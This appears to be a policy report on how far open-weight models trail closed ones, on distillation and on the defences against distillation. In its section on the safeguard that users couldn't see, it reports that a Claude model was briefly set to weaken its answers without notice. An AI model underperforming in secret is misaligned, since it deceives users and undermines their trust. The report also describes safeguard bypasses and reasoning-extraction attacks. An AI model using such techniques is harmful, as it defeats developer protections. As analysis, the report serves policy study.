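A lag measures how old a closed model was when an open model matched it. Closed models may have improved a lot in that time, so the lag doesn't show how far the open model trails the current best one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, it scored 337 points on Raschka's scale, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

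A lag of the same number of months can also mean a larger capability gap than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A four-month lag equals nearly five points at the faster rate and two at the slower one. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now".

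Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was eight points, which the frontier covers in about seven months at 14 points a year. This is much closer to the six months under Epoch AI's stricter rule than to the four months in its headline, which suggests that the headline figure is lower in large part because Epoch AI gives open models the benefit of the doubt.

A government that wants to keep open models behind the frontier should therefore look at how far they trail closed models, while one that wants to keep them below a fixed level of dangerous capability should look at when an open model first reaches that level.

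### Why an open release cannot be undone

When a closed model turns out to be harmful, its developer can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If the site took it down, new users would have more trouble finding it, but nobody could reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

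After publishing a model, the developer also can't monitor misuse by people who run it on their own hardware, because their requests never reach the developer. The developer can supply filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but these are separate programs that users can leave off.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models modified to disable their safeguards. They conclude that no known protection survives enough determined modification, so developers can at most make such modification laborious.

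Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is often unnecessary. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when asked to develop a working exploit over many steps. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of those techniques worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and has an interest in that comparison. But AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

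Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons risks, and another in which it did nothing useful for gpt-oss. It is less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Developers have to remove the material before training, and a government that wants a say in a model's release has to get it before publication. The government can't undo the release of a dangerous model, but if it wrongly delays a harmless one, it can allow the release a month later, with some harm to researchers and to companies that want to run models privately.

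### What the lag means for enforcement

The measurements support the critics of nonproliferation on one important point, that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself keep a capability scarce for long. On every general or cyber index so far, an open model has matched the closed frontier within a year. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that public capabilities trail by a few months at most is too strong, since the lag on private tests and long attacks is more like six to ten months. But a policy that promised permanent denial would fail with either lag.

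Open models may pose a greater risk of misuse than the lag implies. Evaluators switch off many of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Someone planning an attack may therefore get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from a frontier model that refuses.

All of these lags arose under partial restrictions, so we cannot conclude from them that restrictions make no difference. The United States was limiting sales of advanced chips to China, where most of the leading open models come from, but companies there were free to publish their models. The lag might have been shorter without the chip controls, or longer if publication or distillation (training a model on a closed model's outputs) had been limited, and we cannot separate these effects with this data.

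The lag depends on the decisions of a small number of companies. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked up to June 2026, only 23 were better than every open model before them. If the Chinese companies behind some of those 23 had kept their weights private, a rough estimate from Raschka's figures is that the best open model on 3 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days, about twice the actual lag. Before Ergo came out on 1 December, the lag would have been even longer. This assumes that Amazon would have built the same model without Chinese work to learn from, which is uncertain.

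Such a change would make terrorists and criminals wait longer, but it would not slow the Chinese companies, which have their models before anyone can download them. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The open-weight lag is therefore a poor measure of how far one state is behind another, and critics who cite it against chip controls are using evidence about public access to judge national capability.

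Past lags also can't show how long the next one will be, because an average of this kind includes only gaps that have closed. If closed models reached a level that no open model could match for three years, the comparison of 17 benchmarks would show nothing unusual until the three years were up. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI similarly warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

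Since then, open models have repeated at least part of that jump. In late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview five months before. They did not claim that the two models were equally good at it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provided stronger evidence in December. On three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, the open model did about as well as a closed model from June, though neither could complete the hardest range. AISI judged that the lag had broadly held. A similar lag is therefore a reasonable guess for the next jump, but it is based on very few cases.

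A lag of this length gives defenders some time, which they used in 2026. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. But a fix protects users only once it reaches their computers, and attackers can study it in the meantime. In a report listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* research, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

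## How distillation copies a model through its outputs

The Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models have far less computing power than their American competitors. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One common explanation for how they stay within months of the frontier is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

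The big AI companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, such as Google's Gemini Flash (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation matters for nonproliferation because a company can guard a closed model's weights perfectly and still sell answers that help others build a similar model.

### The procedure

The developer starts by choosing prompts that cover the skill it wants. This can be very easy for a narrow skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took ten factual questions about Wikipedia subjects and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Prompts take more work to prepare for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues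 (2026) turned questions from the programmers' help site Stack Overflow into tasks, each with its own isolated environment and automatic tests. They kept a task only if a reference solution passed its tests.

Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. For an agent's task, the reply is a trajectory, a record of every command the teacher issued and what the computer returned.

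The developer then filters out bad replies and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) describes a typical filter, which keeps only the attempts that pass the task's official test. Variety in the training data helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), increasing the number of different trajectories from 250 to 838, while holding the total amount of training text fixed, raised the student's score on a test of command-line work from 48.3% to 50.6%.

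### Two objectives and a grader

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the training program compares the teacher's whole list of probabilities with the student's and minimises the difference:

L_full = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x, y_<t) · log [ p_T(v | x, y_<t) / p_S(v | x, y_<t) ]

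Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the text before position t, v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The sum is zero when the two models' probabilities match everywhere.

This isn't possible through an ordinary API, which returns text without the full probabilities. The developer instead trains the student to make the teacher's sampled answers as likely as possible, which means minimising

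L_text = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first method provides all three numbers at once. The second provides a single word, usually the first, and the developer would need dozens of samples to recover the proportions. But averaged over many samples, L_text differs from L_full only by a constant that depends on the teacher, so both methods aim at the same ideal student. Hiding the probabilities makes copying less efficient without changing what it converges to.

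With both methods, if all the training text comes from the teacher, the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward. Scoring every token requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. A company distilling its own model can get these probabilities, as can anyone distilling an open-weight model, but a customer of a closed model generally can't.

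The customer can still ask the closed model to grade whole answers. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes a grading prompt that instructs the judging model to write its own answer first, then compare two candidate answers with it and correct their errors. Reinforcement learning then uses the grade as the reward. A grade contains much less information than pages of worked reasoning, but it applies to the student's own attempts, so training can reward an answer better than any the teacher would have written.

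### Why worked reasoning teaches more than answers

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT mostly copied its style. Gudibande and colleagues trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise missed their errors.

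Two results from the same experiments have held up better than the "false promise" in the paper's title. The student trained on the 6,000 Wikipedia questions soon came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind, so copying a narrow skill already worked in 2023. Starting from a stronger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data. Base models have become much better since then, and teacher models now write out their reasoning.

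A student model learns much more from worked reasoning than from final answers alone. A worked solution to a maths problem breaks it into steps small enough to imitate and reuse, whereas the student can memorise a final answer without learning how to get it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. It scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning text from commercial frontier models. That text consisted of summaries, since the companies hide the full reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning to set out an answer properly, as a score below 1% on such easy problems suggests that the untrained model was barely attempting them. The gains on a harder set of maths problems were much smaller.

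The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model. The training set had about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's comparison includes four of the students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
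| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student here has only about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters, though R1 uses just 37 billion for each token. The students score close to R1 on MATH. On GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, the smallest scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter base model, but distillation worked better. Epoch AI says these students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek says it fine-tuned them on generated text, which an outsider with enough of R1's answers could also do.

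Much smaller training sets can work too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions to just 920 old competition problems, and the resulting model beat one trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. In the s1 study (Muennighoff et al., 2025), a model trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they must mainly draw out what the base model had already absorbed in pretraining. With a poor base model, they would probably do little.

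### The best model is often not the best teacher

For agents, the habit of checking their work seems especially worth copying. Yang and colleagues had four models solve the same command-line tasks, then trained identical student models, each on 8,100 successful trajectories from one of the four. They tested all the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Actions that follow a relevant check | Score of its 32-billion-parameter student |
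|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 20.6% |

Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest student. It tended to go straight to a solution, while DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly inspected files before changing them and checked the results afterwards. When Yang and colleagues excluded DeepSeek's checking steps from the training signal, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Length alone doesn't explain this, because among DeepSeek's successful attempts at the same task, the longest made worse training material than the shortest. A student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts scored 16.1%, slightly above the one trained on Opus's 8,100 successful attempts.

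*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a teacher with higher scores can teach less if its way of reasoning differs too much from the student's. But the students in these experiments were all small. A model with a trillion parameters may be able to learn from terse expert solutions that don't help one with 32 billion, so these results don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek gain nothing from Claude.

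### What 48 billion tokens can supply

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tokens. If we assume 3,000 per exchange, the total is

16,000,000 × 3,000 = 48,000,000,000

or 48 billion tokens. About 39 billion of that would belong to MiniMax, 10 billion to Moonshot and under half a billion to DeepSeek.

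DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times as many. The estimate depends on the assumed length of each exchange, and agents' exchanges can be long. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion. Even 400 billion is less than 3% of V3's pretraining data.

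But 48 billion tokens is a lot compared with the data used for later training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. The corresponding dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. A set of Claude's answers on this scale could teach a model how to work through a problem, use tools and recover from errors. It could also give the student model a start in a field where it can't yet solve any problems. According to Anthropic, some prompts were meant to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, so part of the value may lie in the tasks rather than the answers.

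Distillation can't replace pretraining, where a model gets most of its knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A company using it still needs chips, a strong base model, and engineers who can make the training work. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages but can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

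### How much of the catching up it explains

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It has the best view of the traffic, but it also has a stake in this claim because it sells the model and supports chip export controls. It argues that without this explanation, the companies' rapid progress would look like evidence that those controls fail.

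Epoch AI suggests, as a weak guess from patchy evidence, that distillation cuts a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold without closing it. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched models that would have needed vastly more pretraining compute, but on GPQA the saving was only severalfold, and one benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation can't be credited with the whole saving. Voters who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, although the gap is wider on some benchmarks.

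The compute saved by distillation lets a developer reach a given capability sooner. If "several times" means threefold, and the cost of reaching that capability falls ninefold a year, as estimated earlier, a developer with a fixed budget gets there log(3) / log(9) years sooner, or six months. The gain is smaller for a company whose budget is growing. Six months would be large compared with the average open-weight lag, which Epoch AI puts at four months for early 2026, but every number in this calculation is a rough estimate.

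Lambert thinks the effect is smaller and shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that developers use distilled answers to about a million prompts to seed a model's reasoning, but that the model needs much more work before it performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. As companies put more into reinforcement learning, this first step accounts for less of the final performance. He also doubts that developers use the strongest closed models as graders on a significant scale, because model-written grades are messy and the calls would cost too much. Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train either model.

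Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, goes further and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't severely hamper Chinese companies. They could pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do, and they copy models mainly because it is cheaper. They could also start reinforcement learning without any worked examples. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% through reinforcement learning alone. Beren works at a company that distils models, but R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying another. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3, R1-Zero's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 had probably learned something from them indirectly.

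*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. It also finds that, behind the frontier, better techniques substantially reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Distillation fits this pattern because it is much more useful for reaching a level another developer has already reached than for setting a new one. It is therefore a bigger problem for a policy that targets a fixed level of capability than for one that targets the frontier.

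Nobody outside the companies can do much better than these estimates. Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the results. Outsiders don't know which answers went into which model, and they lack the means to retrain the models. Toner concludes from the public evidence that distillation provides some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

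scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, proposes an indirect test. Closed models refuse many requests about hacking and weapons, so a rival can't easily copy those skills. If distillation is important, Chinese models should therefore be weaker there than in ordinary coding. GLM-5.2 fits the prediction, since it was closer to the frontier on the coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported than on AISI's simulated network attack. But the length of that attack and tuning to public tests could explain the difference without any distillation. And since GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits a few months later, refusals by the teacher evidently don't keep a skill out of rival models for long, whether those models acquired it by copying or by practice.

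### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

In pure imitation, the best possible student is a perfect copy of the teacher, because both objectives reach their minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Filtering the teacher's outputs can let the student do better. If a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and the developer keeps only those attempts, the student trains only on successes. The developer can also combine several teachers, using each for what it does best, and then continue with reinforcement learning, which does not inherently limit the student to the teacher's level.

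According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, apparently in large part because it was distilled well from Opus.

There is less evidence on distillation by rivals. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day with a test of ten break-ins, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. The break-ins used unpublished vulnerabilities, so Z.ai could not have trained on them. Still, ten scenarios is a small sample, and the distillation is only alleged. If the allegation is false, the result shows a rival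 overtaking an American model without distilling it, which is no more encouraging for efforts to contain the capability.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1 on the same test. While a rival collects a teacher model's answers, trains on them and improves the result, the teacher's developer is working on a successor, so a student can surpass its teacher and still trail the developer's newer model. The developer can also reserve its strongest model for internal use or selected customers, which leaves rivals to learn from a weaker one.

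## Whether access controls can stop distillation

A company that sells a model's answers is also selling training data. A customer who asks Claude to repair a program gets the same kind of text that a rival developer would use for fine-tuning, and the company can rarely tell from a single request which of the two sent it. It can turn some customers away or withhold the part of the output most useful for training, but both measures also hurt honest customers.

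### The campaigns so far

OpenAI was already objecting to distillation in early 2025. According to Interconnects, around the release of R1 it accused DeepSeek of bypassing the OpenAI API's restrictions to take reasoning that the API normally hid.

In February 2026 Anthropic traced the 16 million exchanges it had found to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's campaign was small but targeted. It had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

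By September the numbers were much larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distillation and gave totals for five of them. The report also notes that Google had published a report on hostile distillation earlier in the year. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
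|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. Estimates of copied text based on February's figures now look low. At 3,000 tokens per exchange, 190 million exchanges come to 570 billion tokens. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed, they come to 1.9 to 4.8 trillion, or 13% to 32% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. No single company had all of this, and the companies used some of the exchanges to grade or clean data they already had.

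Some of the companies didn't have to write their own prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used its models through coding tools. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own reseller of American models, behind a shell company, to gather such transcripts. These requests are especially hard to filter because they come from people doing ordinary work.

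### How Anthropic identified the companies

To identify who ran the February campaigns, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

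The certification company AI CERTs reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not commented publicly and that no independent investigator had verified the evidence. It also suggested that legitimate large-scale benchmarking could resemble some of the flagged patterns. Benchmarking might explain heavy use of a single account, but an honest tester has little reason to spread its work over thousands of accounts with false identities.

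The amount each company took is less certain. Resellers mix traffic from many customers, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders cannot verify its totals.

The law offers developers limited help even when they know who is responsible for distillation, so for now they depend mostly on their own measures. LawAI thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Distillation often breaches a developer's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would leave the word without a clear limit.

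### Keeping rivals out

The bluntest measure is a regional ban. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). The ban closes a large market to Anthropic and excludes many people who have no interest in training a model. It has also created business for proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere under false identities and resell access to them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

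When Anthropic bans accounts, these services replace them. After it shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so it can act against all of them together.

Anthropic's total bans rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to a later update (Anthropic, 2026). Those figures cover every kind of violation, and distillers account for only a small part of them. Bans linked to distillation number in the tens of thousands, and some came within two hours of the first attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

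Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get, because a reseller needs a convincing person or company rather than just a new email address. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks inconvenience legitimate customers who trigger them by mistake. They are also less useful against a reseller with stolen credentials from a real business, since that business may pass any check.

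### Spotting and blocking extraction

Traffic classifiers are programs that check requests for signs of distillation. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variants from coordinated accounts can be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's newer classifier works in two stages and looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests.

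Even a low error rate can matter to customers who run agents, because an agent may send hundreds of requests during one job. If the classifier blocked one in a thousand legitimate requests at random, a job with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.999^200). In practice, the errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work, such as research on how models reason, so most customers would never notice them.

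Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests where the filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If each attempt costs c and a fraction s of attempts succeed, each success costs

c / s

so an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred tries pays a hundred times the normal price. Before the change, the ninety-nine failures would have been free. Anthropic also puts tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. The charge falls on honest customers too when the filter makes a mistake, and it does little to deter a reseller who pays with a stolen card.

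### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want Claude's reasoning more than its final answers, as the previous section explains. Anthropic trained models on records from Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing only summaries therefore makes copying less effective, but a model trained on them can still solve more than seven in ten of the test's tasks.

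Anthropic gives API customers an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning, which their software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue it. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers to see how the model reached an answer, and it leaves researchers with less material to study. Google once showed Gemini's reasoning to users, and prominent early research on reasoning models built on it. Google later hid the reasoning, which Interconnects attributes to concern about distillation.

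The encryption had a weakness, because Claude has to be able to read the reasoning. Rival developers found ways to manipulate a conversation so that Claude would print the reasoning. One company ran an experiment of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. If an API account created since 31 August 2026 edits the earlier part of a conversation, Claude can't use the reasoning that came after that part. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, this rule applies to every API account. On these and some other recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. A banned distiller that moves its transcripts to a new account can therefore do less with them.

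Many legitimate developers also edit earlier turns, for instance to shorten a long conversation or change an agent's tools. They must either adapt their software or let the API discard the affected reasoning, which can make Claude produce many more tokens afterwards. Anthropic has built replacements for the most common kinds of editing, so much of this burden should be temporary.

### What the October result means

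Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The reduction was measured in reasoning tokens. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them. A rival that trains only on answers and summaries may have lost much less data.

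Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect, so if a distiller learns to evade the new classifier, the defences will look more successful. Evasion probably doesn't fully explain a fall this large, since measures such as preserved thinking block a technique whether or not Anthropic recognises the person using it. But nobody outside the company has checked the result.

Even a large percentage cut can leave plenty of data. Blocking 90% of the 190 million exchanges in the September report would leave 19 million, more than Anthropic found in February. Blocking 99% would leave 1.9 million, or about 270,000 for each of the seven developers. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. The units differ, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that a 99% cut would hurt a distiller far more than a 90% cut. The first examples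 also tend to teach a model the most, so cutting the data by 90% removes less than 90% of the benefit.

Distillers can also switch providers, as Anthropic has already seen. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards on that subject. It gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff chose these models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Z.ai may have lost little by switching, since in experiments by Yang and colleagues the strongest model was the worst teacher, at least for small student models.

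Anthropic has therefore urged other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models to adopt similar defences. These companies have a financial reason not to, since distillers are often paying customers and good defences cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests for trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. That is small compared with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, and some of the payments would have come from stolen cards. A smaller provider with spare capacity might find the business harder to refuse.

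### The safeguard that users couldn't see

A drawback of all the measures so far is that a distiller can tell when they have worked. If it gets an error message or a block of reasoning is missing, it knows to try something else. A model that quietly gave worse answers would provide no such signal, and the distiller might train on the bad data.

Anthropic tried a version of this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The model's system card, a technical report released with it, described a safeguard that would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit Claude's effectiveness without notifying the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). The safeguard covered a wider range of work on building advanced models than distillation, although some news outlets called it a defence against distillation. Anthropic argued that the restriction avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate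 these terms".

Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days of the launch, after an outcry from AI researchers. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

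Honest users can't detect a hidden safeguard either. A researcher whose experiment fails because of a deliberately weakened answer might blame the idea instead, and anyone doing similar work has reason to doubt even the good answers. A visible refusal reveals more to distillers, but it lets legitimate users complain or switch to another tool.

### Selling only to vetted organisations

The strongest access control is to sell a model only to organisations that the developer has checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In September it said it had not observed any attempt to distil either, although all seven Chinese developers had targeted its public models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting prevents distillation, because rivals had easier targets. Vetting can also fail, and unauthorised users did get access to Mythos.

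Vetting also did not keep Mythos's abilities scarce for long, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro reproduced some of them within about six months. Their Chinese developers may have drawn on less protected models or relied mostly on their own reinforcement learning. Either way, controlling who used Mythos did not let Anthropic control when others built a similar model.

A developer can also require vetting only for certain tasks, which keeps most of the model's value available to the public. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals has had three levels of access since October 2026. Customers outside the program can still look for flaws in their own code and fix known problems, but Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware or testing exploits.

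Vetting by task is better suited to preventing direct misuse than to preventing distillation. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning carrying over. If that is right, a rival can learn much of what it needs from ordinary programming answers, and the developer would have to restrict access to the whole model to prevent distillation.

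Selling only to a few hundred vetted organisations would be far more expensive than refusing known distillers. A developer relies on ordinary sales to help pay for the computers that train its next model, so it would struggle to keep up with competitors that sell to everyone. The public would lose too, because most people who want a better model for medicine, teaching or software have no plans to copy it. Small organisations are the least able to get through vetting, and some of them would need the model to defend themselves against attackers using open-weight models.

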